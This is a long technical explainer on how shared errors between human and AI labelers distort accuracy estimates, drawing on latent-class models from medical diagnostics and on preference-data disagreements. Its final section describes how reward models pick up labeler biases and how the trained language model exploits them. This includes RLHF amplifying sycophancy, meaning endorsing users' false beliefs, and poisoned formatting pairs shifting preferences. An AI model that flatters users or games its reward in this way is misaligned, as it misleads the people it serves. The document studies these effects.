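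Shared errors also make small differences between systems look more certain than they are. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges compared two sets of answers on 100 prompts. A test that counted all 1,000 votes as separate evidence found a statistically significant difference, while a test that counted each prompt once did not. On one type of prompt, the two tests disagreed this way in 28 percent of simulated comparisons.

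Adding weaker but different judges has mixed results. When Hossain and colleagues added the five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three judges from different companies still did better on their own, at 93.3 percent.

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong options. Some of that excess is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. When Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer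 key, it inflated the scores of weaker models by accepting wrong answers that matched its own.

AI judges can also agree with each other more than people do. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students and three AI judges rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. The correlation between each judge's ratings and the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but not a valid substitute for people.

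That conclusion may underrate the judges. The students gave nearly everything a high rating and were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time, which leaves little variation to measure. If the correlation between two students' ratings is about 0.09, even a judge that perfectly tracked what their ratings have in common would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with the average of three. The study covers just 22 cases, but it does show that AI judges can agree closely with each other while agreeing only weakly with people. A latent-class model fitted to all six sets of ratings would tend to favor the judges' ratings.

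### Where shared errors come from

Common training is the obvious explanation for shared errors, but the evidence is incomplete. In Kim and colleagues' exam data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further on preference data, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That kind of training alone therefore doesn't seem to cause the overlap in errors among leading models.

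*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models share errors even with a different kind of AI judge, one built specifically to make decisions. It lists possible causes, including overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions, similar training and a reluctance to award top marks, but concludes that its data can't distinguish between them.

Labelers can also make the same mistakes because they see the same limited evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference was either a human reading of the same image given to the AI or could not be determined. That is a serious weakness because ordinary dental X-rays don't show most of these lesions. In a study of teeth from human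 cadavers, readers of a single digital X-ray found 27 percent of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed, while readers of a three-dimensional scan found 89 percent.

Alkhattab and Bokhary work out what this could do to a reported sensitivity. Suppose an AI system flags 90 percent of the lesions that a human reader sees on the X-ray and 2 percent of everything else. If the human sees 27 percent of the real lesions, and the AI does no better than its usual false-positive rate on the rest, its true sensitivity is:

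0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 = 26 percent

An AI would do better than this if it noticed things the reader misses, and slightly worse if it missed exactly the same things. The review also describes a commercial system that scored 92.3 percent when judged against people who read the same X-rays, and 47.9 percent in another study that judged it against three-dimensional scans. The two studies used different patients, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap.

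Hiding the AI's output from the human reader prevents incorporation bias and anchoring, but it doesn't help when neither can see the lesion. Similarly, if a person and an AI labeler both check a summary without the original article, both will probably accept an invented quotation that fits the story. A third labeler who has the article will catch it, but a model that assumes labelers make errors independently will count that labeler as wrong.

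Some human labels may be partly AI-generated. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed people for using AI to do their work. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, one of the companies, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. The report relies on internal documents and a few anonymous contractors, so we can't tell from it how common the practice is. According to the instructions for people who check contractors' work, AI-detection tools are unreliable and should not be used.

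A modest amount of copying is enough to distort the estimates. If the human in the earlier example of three labelers with independent errors secretly copies AI 1 on one pair in five, the human's accuracy rises from 75 to 77 percent, and agreement with AI 1 rises from 67.5 to 74 percent. The latent-class estimate of AI 1's accuracy is then 89 percent instead of the true 85. The estimate for AI 2, which nobody copied, falls to 77 percent instead of the true 80. A developer comparing the two AI labelers would see a gap of 13 points (before rounding) instead of the true 5.

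### Models with room for shared errors

Statisticians have several ways to build shared errors into a latent-class model. The simplest is an extra term for one pair of labelers that raises the chance of both being wrong together. A *random-effects* model instead gives every item an unobserved score, such as how severe a patient's infection is, that changes every test's chance of success at once. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, write the sensitivity of test j for patient i as:

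sensitivity = σ(αⱼ + βⱼ × sᵢ)

Here σ is the logistic function, sᵢ is the patient's score, αⱼ sets the test's typical sensitivity, and βⱼ controls how strongly the score affects it. If β is 0 for every test, the errors are independent. With a typical sensitivity of 65 percent and β = 1, the test's sensitivity is between 48 and 78 percent for the middle half of patients. Two tests that depend on the score will tend to miss the same mild cases.

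A *finite mixture* model assumes that some items are so clear that every labeler gets them right, and that errors occur only among the rest. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) compares this approach with random effects for tests of schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms.

All of these models add unknowns, and three labelers provide no spare information with which to estimate them. In the example at the start of this section, the developer sees only how often each two labelers agree. If the human's errors are independent of the AI labelers' but the AI labelers may share errors, every row of this table fits those agreement rates exactly:

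| Pairs both AI labelers get wrong | Human accuracy | AI 1 accuracy | AI 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent errors) | 69% | 95% | 89% |
| 5% | 72% | 90% | 85% |
| 10% (the truth) | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| 15% | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 20% | 86% | 74% | 71% |
| 26% | 100% | 68% | 65% |

In the first row, AI 1 is far better than the human, and in the last row the human is perfect. These rows predict identical data, so no test of fit can distinguish between them.

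With a fourth labeler, researchers can test the model's fit, but such tests are weak. Van Smeden and colleagues (2016) found that standard tests of overall fit often miss dependence in small samples. Albert and Dodd (2004), as cited by Koukounari and colleagues, found that with ten or fewer diagnostic tests, researchers can rarely tell from the data which form of dependence is present. Assuming a different form can substantially change the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence.

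Checks of model fit can also flag the wrong labelers. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 datasets with four diagnostic tests, two of which shared errors on patients who had the disease. They fitted a model that assumed independence and applied three common checks for dependence. The checks flagged the two dependent tests in only 10 to 12 percent of the datasets, but flagged the two tests whose errors were independent in 50 to 65 percent.

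This happens because the model adjusts its estimates to fit the strongest agreement in the data. In one scenario, all four tests had 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, and half of the patients were ill. Without shared errors, any two tests would have agreed on 82 percent of patients. Shared errors raised the agreement between the first two tests to 87 percent. The fitted model accounted for most of this increase by overestimating the sensitivity of those two tests and underestimating the specificity of the other two. It then predicted that the other two would agree on 79 percent of patients, but they agreed on 82 percent, so the checks found the problem in that pair.

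Suppose two AI labelers share errors and two human labelers don't. A developer who adds a dependence term wherever the fit is worst could easily add it to the human pair and keep counting the AI labelers' shared mistakes as accuracy. The checks did reliably identify the dependent pair in some scenarios where the independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones, but those scenarios don't cover the case where the AI labelers are the more accurate pair.

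More data doesn't solve this. Across all scenarios, the model overestimated the sensitivity of the dependent tests by a median of 9 points, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 18 percent of the time. With 5,000 patients, the intervals contained it about 5 percent of the time, because they had narrowed around the wrong value.

It can still be reasonable to assume that errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of tests for a genetic variant, argues that errors are unlikely to be related when laboratories use different methods, and it found no convincing evidence that they were. The argument from different methods is stronger, because checks of fit often miss dependence, but it is harder to make for two language models that read the same text.

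Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence between errors even when researchers aren't sure it exists, because the model that does so lost little precision in their simulations. Those simulations included one test, similar to a laboratory culture, whose errors were known to be independent of those of the other four. A developer can try to create the same situation by including a labeler that works from different evidence, such as a person who has the source documents or a program that runs the code.

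### Evidence from outside the labels

The most dependable remedy is to verify a random sample of items, including some on which everyone agrees. Suppose an expert who is always right checks 200 of the 2,000 pairs. The expert should find about 20 on which both AI labelers are wrong, compared with the 6 expected if their errors were independent. The human will disagree with both AI labelers on about 52 of the checked pairs, and the AI labelers will be right on about 37 of those, or 71 percent. The model that assumes independence puts that figure at 98.6 percent.

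The checked items can also anchor a latent-class model. Koukounari and colleagues simulated this with five tests. Their hardest scenario had 250 people, 8 percent prevalence and errors that depended on an unobserved score. The average error in the estimated sensitivities ranged from 40 points too low to 20 points too high. Knowing the true status of 20 percent of the people reduced the average error to 10 points or less. Verifying some cases mattered much more than choosing the right form of dependence.

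Twenty percent may still be too few when positives are rare. At 8 percent prevalence, a sample of 50 people contains only about four infected people, which is very little evidence about sensitivity. With 1,000 people in the study, the remaining errors were much smaller.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, compared the two approaches for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In a simulation, they estimated an agent's success rate from three AI judges without human labels. The estimate's average error rose from 0.85 to 3.43 percentage points as the judges' errors became more dependent on one another. When people checked a random 10 percent of the agent's attempts, the error stayed between 0.62 and 0.96 percentage points.

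The audited estimate works much like prediction-powered inference. It stays unbiased even if the AI judges are inaccurate, because the evaluator controls which attempts people check. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend auditing by default whenever there is money for human labels.

However, they define success as matching the expert's label, so the audit can't correct the expert's mistakes. Suppose the expert who checks the 200 pairs finds confident answers as convincing as the AI labelers do, and accepts their shared wrong label half the time. The audit would then put AI 1 at 90 percent instead of 85, AI 2 at 85 instead of 80, and the human at 72.5 instead of 75. An auditor needs more skill than the labelers and also better evidence, such as the original documents.

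By planting errors, a developer can test whether two labelers make the same mistakes without needing an expert to find the correct labels. The developer inserts a false date or a broken line of code into sound answers, mixes them with unaltered ones, and counts how often both labelers miss the same error. If each labeler misses 20 of 100 planted errors and their mistakes are independent, both should miss about 4 of the same errors, so an overlap of 15 means they share a blind spot.

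Results on planted errors may not carry over to real ones. Laboratories often test diagnostic methods on samples to which they have added a parasite or its DNA, and Vital, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Leishmania in dogs*, note that the resulting accuracy figures often differ substantially from those in field studies. They add that such tests assume the planting worked and the unaltered samples are clean. Both assumptions apply to text, where an inserted "error" must not happen to be true and the unaltered passages must be free of errors. A planted false date may also be easier to notice than a false claim that a model generated to fit its own argument. Planted errors are therefore better for showing that labelers share a blind spot than for proving that they don't.

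Labels can be checked against later events that no labeler saw. For example, a forecast may prove wrong, or a program that two labelers approved may crash in use. Two of the 44 dental studies labeled X-rays by how treatment turned out three or nine years later. Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that those labels are independent of the image but don't show whether a lesion was present, because a lesion can be present and still heal. Labels can also affect which outcomes people observe. If a developer discards every program that a labeler rejects, nobody will learn which of those programs would have worked.

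Where none of these checks is possible, a developer can report a range instead of a single figure. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe a method that bounds a test's sensitivity and specificity when the reference's error rates are known. Ameur and colleagues calculate a similar range for three AI judges by limiting how strongly the judges' errors may depend on each other. In their example, the true success rate was 52.5 percent. Assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2 percent, and allowing for all the dependence in the simulation gave a range of 41.3 to 59.7 percent.

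The limit has to come from outside the three judges' labels, such as from an earlier audit of similar items. Even a wide range can be enough to choose between two labelers. If such an audit suggested that AI 1 and AI 2 are both wrong on 5 to 15 percent of pairs, the human's accuracy would be between 72 and 80 percent and AI 1's between 80 and 90 percent. AI 1 would be at least as accurate as the human throughout that range, so a developer who had to choose one of them could choose AI 1 without knowing exactly how many errors the AI labelers share.

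## When people differ and neither label is wrong

An error rate measures how often labels differ from the correct answers, even if nobody knows those answers. But some items have no single correct answer, because the instructions leave something open or because people want different things. On these items, a method designed to identify the mistaken labeler will still mark one as mistaken, even when neither label is wrong.

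### Three kinds of conflict

In a *factual conflict*, one labeler is mistaken. In the earlier example about South Africa's president, a labeler who preferred the answer naming Jacob Zuma because they thought he was still in office would be wrong, and checking a news site would confirm it.

In an *ambiguity conflict*, the instructions allow two readings. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as robust and scalable, while the other displayed the program's command prompt and waited for input. Each is sensible under one reading of the request. Instructions to labelers can be just as unclear, for example if they ask for the "more helpful" answer without specifying whether a warning counts as help.

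In a *preference conflict*, labelers understand the request in the same way but want different things. For example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. A labeler could prefer either response, and no fact or clarification would prove them wrong.

The medical methods are all designed for factual conflicts. A resolver decides which label is correct, a composite overrides some of its components, a panel looks for the true diagnosis, and a latent-class model estimates an error rate for every labeler. Suppose three labelers compare many pairs of answers, each with one short and one long answer, and two always prefer the short answer while the third always prefers the long one. The formula for three labelers then gives the first two an accuracy of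 100 percent and the third an accuracy of 0, although nobody has made a mistake.

### What a latent class means

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, raise a more basic objection, which they credit to earlier critics. Latent-class analysis estimates how accurately a test detects a disease without a clinical definition of the disease, so the accuracy figures aren't well defined either. The standard model divides patients into two groups within which the test results look independent of one another. Researchers call one group "diseased," but they can't learn from the model what its members have in common.

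Data on hearing tests show how misleading that name can be. Pepe and Janes had the results of three tests for 666 subjects and also knew who was truly impaired. They fitted the model without this knowledge, then compared its estimates with the subjects' true status.

| | Latent-class estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subjects with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
| Sensitivity of the three tests | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 62%, 75% |
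| False-positive rates | 13%, 13%, 31% | 40%, 36%, 54% |
| Chance of impairment if all three tests are positive | 99% | 63% |
| Chance of impairment if all three are negative | 1% | 23% |

The tests shared errors, which the model counted as accuracy. Pepe and Janes could discover this only because they had a definition of impaired hearing and a way to check who met it. Without a definition, nobody could say what the 54 percent was a percentage of.

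The working paper strongly cautions against latent-class analysis when only three tests are available. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), is milder and concludes that researchers must justify their assumptions about how the tests depend on one another, partly with "a clear clinical definition of disease."

A composite reference avoids the objection by stipulating a definition. When nobody can define the true disease status, Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend a rule that reflects the "provisional working definition" and identifies people who would benefit from treatment. They call the subjectivity of such rules the method's most glaring disadvantage, but critics can at least see what a rule counts as disease and argue for changing it. A panel also settles on a definition, but outsiders may not be able to see it unless the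 members write down their criteria.

A drawback of defining a label by a rule is that the rule then can't be wrong. If "ill" means "positive on two of four tests," an infected patient with only one positive test is healthy by definition. Anchoring a latent-class model to an audit sample also partly answers the objection, because the classes then take on the auditors' definition.

### Tuberculosis tests that find different patients

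A definition can depend on its purpose, as it does with tuberculosis. Some tests detect bacteria in the airways, some detect the body's inflammatory response, and X-rays show damage to the lungs. Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues argue in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (2025) that a test's sensitivity measures the overlap between the patients it can detect and the patients researchers count as ill.

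They illustrate this with a hypothetical tongue swab that detects only fairly large amounts of bacteria. Among people with a positive sputum culture, the swab finds 33 percent of those in the general population, 55 percent of those who have a cough, and 68 percent of those who seek care. If researchers use the DNA test Xpert as the reference instead of culture, the same swab finds 80 percent of the positive cases among people who seek care.

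A campaign to stop the spread of tuberculosis mainly needs to find people with many bacteria in their airways. A program to prevent deaths may focus more on people whose infection has spread through the body, whom sputum culture often misses. Kendall and colleagues suggest matching the reference to the part of the disease the test is meant to find. The label "harmful" can likewise cover different things, such as insults and instructions for making a weapon. An AI labeler that flags only dangerous instructions would score poorly against a reference that includes insults, but it might be exactly what a developer needs.

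### What people disagree about

Many conflicts in preference datasets aren't about facts. Zhang and colleagues examined individual votes and found that annotators preferred different answers in 39 percent of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Three of the researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes. Length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous requests played a part in 20 and 22 percent, respectively, and errors in the responses in only 14 and 24 percent.

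Disagreement over a single pair could have several causes, and the researchers agreed only moderately on what they were (kappa just under 0.6). Even when a response contained an error, the labelers may not have made a mistake, because two people can notice the same flaw and differ on how much it matters.

An AI judge that could declare a tie still picked a winner in most of the pairs on which people were divided. On MultiPref, it did so about as often for these pairs (73.8 percent) as for those on which people agreed (73.1 percent). On HelpSteer2, it did so somewhat less often for the divided pairs (57.3 percent, compared with 64.6 percent). The judge was a model from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may distinguish the two cases better. But a developer shouldn't assume that people would agree just because an AI labeler picks a clear winner.

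### When several ratings are acceptable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies *rating indeterminacy*, where more than one rating of an item is reasonable. Most studies use *forced choice*, in which each rater must pick one option. The paper instead proposes asking each rater for a *response set*, which contains every option the rater finds reasonable.

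An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates three sources of variation in forced-choice ratings: real differences in how raters see an item, lapses of attention, and the way raters choose when they find several options reasonable. Suppose 30 percent of raters think an answer is clearly toxic, 20 percent think it clearly isn't, and 50 percent find both ratings reasonable. If four fifths of this last group say "not toxic" when they have to choose, 60 percent of all raters will say "not toxic." If four fifths say "toxic" instead, 70 percent will say "toxic," so the majority label reverses even though nobody's opinion of the answer has changed.

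Forced-choice labels can make a worse AI judge look better. Suppose that of 100 answers, 30 are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly fine and 30 are borderline, and that people who have to choose a label call the borderline answers "not toxic." Judge A gets every clear case right but calls the borderline answers "toxic," so it agrees with people on 70 answers. Judge B calls the borderline answers "not toxic" but misses 10 of the 30 clearly toxic ones, so it agrees with people on 90. A developer who relies on forced-choice agreement would pick Judge B.

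Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. In the largest gap they report, which is not typical, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed 31 percent worse than judges chosen with response sets. A developer can avoid this risk with fairly little extra work by asking raters for response sets on the items used to choose a judge.

### When the evidence doesn't settle the answer

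Labelers can also disagree because nobody has enough evidence. A rash usually has a true diagnosis, but a photograph may not reveal it. *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) found significant uncertainty about the correct diagnosis for most cases in a dermatology dataset. Evaluations that ignored this uncertainty could overestimate an AI system's performance by several percentage points.

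Dermatologists often list several possible conditions in order of likelihood. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), by Stutz and colleagues, turns such lists into a probability for each condition. One simple method gives a first choice 1 point and a second choice half a point. If two dermatologists rank eczema ahead of psoriasis and a third reverses the order, eczema gets 2.5 of the 4.5 points, or 56 percent, and psoriasis gets 44 percent. An AI system that answers "eczema" would earn full credit if eczema were the only label, but only 0.56 on average if the evaluator takes this uncertainty into account.

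Keeping the uncertainty can also change which model ranks first. Suppose experts split 60–40 in favor of a diagnosis. Model A gives it a probability of 95 percent and Model B gives it 60 percent. Against the majority label, A has a squared error of 0.0025 and B has 0.16, so A ranks first by a wide margin. If the diagnosis is correct in 60 percent of such cases, A's average squared error is 0.36 and B's is 0.24, so B ranks first. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) warns of this bias against models that express realistic uncertainty. It also cites a 2018 study in which the rankings in medical-imaging competitions changed with the choice of annotators and the method of combining their labels.

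Divided labels can also hide real differences in skill. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority label of five other radiologists as the reference. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. The radiologists scored 0.98 at spotting medical devices when the reference panel was unanimous, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 each scored more than 0.22 lower. When the panel split 3–2, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the four models tested averaged 0.76.

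The models' small lead on the divided images doesn't show that they read those images better, since a different panel of five might well have chosen the opposite labels. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. For a developer comparing a human labeler with an AI labeler, the most informative items to start with are those on which an independent group agrees.

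Disagreement among experts may not mean that an item is ambiguous. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, showed six experienced dermatologists 190 skin images that a set of neural networks had all misclassified and 80 that the networks had all classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the reference labels fell from a kappa of 0.61 on the images the networks got right to 0.08 on those they got wrong, and their agreement with each other fell from 0.46 to 0.28.

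Cino and colleagues name poor image quality as a primary cause, but it gave the dermatologists trouble on only 18 of the 270 images. Wrong reference labels may explain some of the rest, since the researchers selected images on which every network contradicted the reference. A biopsy could settle many of these cases, but no further evidence could show which necklace answer is better.

### Alternatives to a single label

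A developer can record a *label distribution*, such as 60 percent for one answer and 40 percent for the other. *The problem with the ‘truth’*, a paper on AI diagnosis of endometriosis, recommends this when radiologists or types of scan disagree, because a forced consensus would hide real doubt. A distribution preserves more information than a majority vote, but it requires several labels per item and mixes mistakes with legitimate differences. It is also imprecise when there are few labelers. If 60 percent of people prefer one answer, a random group of three will still favor the other 35 percent of the time. Asking one AI labeler repeatedly doesn't solve this, because its answers show how much that model varies, not how people differ.

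A *set of acceptable answers* is simpler. It lets a developer accept either response to the PostgreSQL request while still rejecting one that is wrong under both readings. Careless labelers can accept everything without being caught, so the developer should include some items with clearly unacceptable answers. A set also doesn't show which of two acceptable answers is better, and "acceptable to someone" is too low a standard for dangerous instructions.

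Breaking labels down by group shows disagreements that an average hides. Suppose 20 percent of a population belongs to a group that an insult targets. If 90 percent of that group and 20 percent of everyone else call a message hateful, only 34 percent of the whole population does, and a majority vote would label it not hateful. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which annotators who knew about gang-related activity labeled data very differently from those who didn't. That difference may come from knowledge rather than preference, which is another reason to record who chose each label.

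However, collecting group labels requires more annotators and sensitive personal information about them, and people within a group disagree too. Someone also has to choose the groups. And if a model gives everyone the same answer, the developer still has to decide how much weight each group's view should get.

A *written policy* makes one answer correct. If a policy says that simple questions should get answers under 100 words unless the user asks for detail, the 53-word answer about necklaces is better. A labeler who chooses the other answer has made an error, so developers can again use all the methods for resolving factual conflicts. A policy is also much cheaper than collecting many labels for every item. But high accuracy then shows only that labelers follow the policy, and they can agree very closely even when the policy is bad.

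Developers also need to give the policy to their AI judges, which may otherwise apply their own preferences. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs in which one response complied with a request, the other refused, and people disagreed about which was better. The AI judge preferred the response that complied 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. If a developer had decided that a model should refuse whenever any labeler thinks it should, a model that followed this policy would lose most of these comparisons.

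Deciding who should write the labeling criteria is harder. In medicine, Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend following diagnostic guidelines and consulting experts. No profession has similar authority over how a chatbot should discuss a disputed political question. *LLJ Cards*, a checklist for people who use AI judges, includes questions about how they selected their criteria and whose values those criteria "embed".

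A developer is responsible for what its model does, so it has a good claim to write the safety rules. It has a weaker claim to decide matters of taste, where a policy can tell the model to follow the user's stated wishes. For contested values, the developer can at least publish the policy and the share of labelers who would have chosen differently. Outsiders then know what to object to, although publication alone gives them no power to change the policy.

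### Telling the conflicts apart

An easy first step is to have each labeler label some items again several weeks later, without seeing their earlier labels. If people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, carelessness or indifference may explain much of the conflict. Stable labels suggest a real difference, which could come from a preference or a false belief. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents that AI judges contradict themselves too, though a consistent AI judge can still be wrong.

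The team can also ask labelers for a short reason for their choice. "Zuma is no longer president" is a claim that someone can check. "I thought the user wanted a role-play" points to an ambiguity, and "too long" points to a preference. These reasons are only clues, because people sometimes make them up after choosing a label, and an AI labeler's explanation may not reflect what produced its label.

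The team can test for ambiguity more directly by rewriting the instructions. For the PostgreSQL request, they can ask new labelers which response is better if the user wants a simulated server, and then which is better if the user wants a description of one. If the new labelers agree under each reading, the original conflict was about what the user wanted. Adding "prefer the shorter answer" would be a poor test, because it would also remove a conflict over preferences, by overruling one side.

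The test needs a comparison group, since labelers will agree on some disputed items the second time by chance. Suppose two new labelers judge 200 disputed pairs, a random half under the old instructions and the rest under clearer ones. They disagree on 45 of the first 100 pairs and 20 of the second 100. The clearer instructions therefore settled about 25 disputes per 100, since about 55 of the 80 agreements would have been expected under the old instructions. If a fact-check then settles 5 of the remaining 20, the other 15 probably involve different preferences or insufficient evidence. The team can look for better evidence where a true answer exists, and choose a policy or keep more than one label where none exists.

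## What the choice of label does to the trained model

A reward model learns from whichever label the developer records. If the wrong labels are scattered at random, the model can usually still rank answers correctly, although it needs more data. If the errors follow a pattern, such as favoring the longer answer, the reward model learns that pattern, and the language model trained on its scores learns to exploit it. The kind of error in a set of labels can therefore matter more than the error rate.

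### Random errors

The *Bradley–Terry model* gives answer A a probability of σ(r_A − r_B) of beating answer B, where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With enough data, the gap between the two scores approaches ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of labels that favor A. If 90 percent of the labels favor A, the gap is about 2.2.

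Now suppose that each label has a probability e of being flipped, whatever the answers are like. The share of labels that favor A becomes:

recorded P = (1 − e) × P + e × (1 − P) = (1 − 2e) × P + e

This moves every P closer to 50 percent but never across it, as long as e is below one half. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the gaps change as follows:

| True share favoring A | True score gap | Recorded share | Learned score gap |
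|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 |

Flipped labels leave the order of the responses intact but shrink the largest gaps between them the most, so the reward model is less able to distinguish a clear win from an overwhelming one. The flips also make each label less informative, so if a fraction e of labels is flipped, detecting a slight preference takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or four times as many when e is 25 percent.

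*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment with random label errors. Reward models trained with 25 percent of their labels corrupted stayed competitive with one trained on clean labels. With every label corrupted, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark fell to 53 percent, about the level of guessing. "Corrupted" evidently means replaced with a random label, which is often still right, since flipping every label would have pushed accuracy far below 50 percent. Accuracy held up well on safety questions but fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

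### Errors that follow a feature

The AI labeler is right on 85 percent of the earlier 2,000 pairs, so it makes 300 errors. Suppose the longer answer is better in 1,600 pairs and the shorter one in 400. If the errors fall at random, the labeler is right on about 85 percent of each group. If it makes all 300 by choosing the longer answer when the shorter one is better, it is right on every pair in the first group but on only 25 percent of the second. A reward model trained on those labels will tend to prefer the worse answer in the second group.

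*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why training picks up such patterns readily. In its simplest form, fitting a reward model is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Any feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones gets a weight, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

The last stage of training then magnifies the pattern. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × r), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favors high scores, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose labelers choose the longer of two equally good answers 62 percent of the time, which produces a score gap of 0.5, and the original model writes long and short answers equally often. After training, the model writes the long one 62 percent of the time if β is 1, 88 percent if β is 4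 and 99 percent if β is 10.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result and tests it on sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. The researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing responses had the higher average score and fell on the others.

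Shapira and colleagues trace this bias to labelers who favor agreement, and take this finding as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight. If the labelers are people, always keeping the human label preserves the bias, but an AI labeler that also favors agreement would be no improvement.

A small number of labels that share a pattern can change what a reward model prefers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed all answers with bold text from a preference dataset, then added pairs of answers that were identical except that one had bold text, and labeled that one as better. When these pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data, the reward model's rate of preferring the bold answer in test pairs rose from 57.5 to 88 percent. Language models trained with biased reward models then used more bold text and lists, especially when they kept writing new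 answers for the reward model to score. The answers within each added pair and test pair differed only in formatting, so the result doesn't show that the reward model would prefer a bold answer with a serious error to a correct one without bold text.

Some patterned errors do less harm than random ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on comparisons between pairs of movement clips. A program supplied correct labels, and the researchers corrupted 10 to 40 percent of them in different ways. The training method included a filter designed to catch random errors.

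How much wrong labels harm the trained model depends partly on which pairs are mislabeled. With 30 percent of labels wrong, one robot reached an average score of 473 when the errors were random, but only 182 when they fell on the pairs the reward model was least certain about. With 40 percent wrong, another robot scored 360 when the errors fell on pairs of similar movements and 120 when they were random. Results varied widely between runs. An AI labeler's errors also fell mostly on similar pairs in a pole-balancing task, where a small model from the Qwen family mislabeled 45.8 percent of pairs. The system still learned well because most of the mislabeled pairs were nearly identical images, but it failed completely with the same rate of random errors.

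### Keeping one label or dropping the pair

A developer might have labels from the AI labeler discussed earlier, which errs only by choosing longer answers, and from a human who is right on 75 percent of pairs and errs at random. When the two disagree, the developer can use the human's label, use the AI's, drop the pair, or have a perfect expert decide.

| Labels used for training | Pairs | Correct overall | Correct where the shorter answer is better |
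|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2,000 | 75% | 75% |
| AI | 2,000 | 85% | 25% |
| Agreements only | 1,350 | 94% | 50% |
| Agreements plus expert rulings | 2,000 | 96% | 81% |

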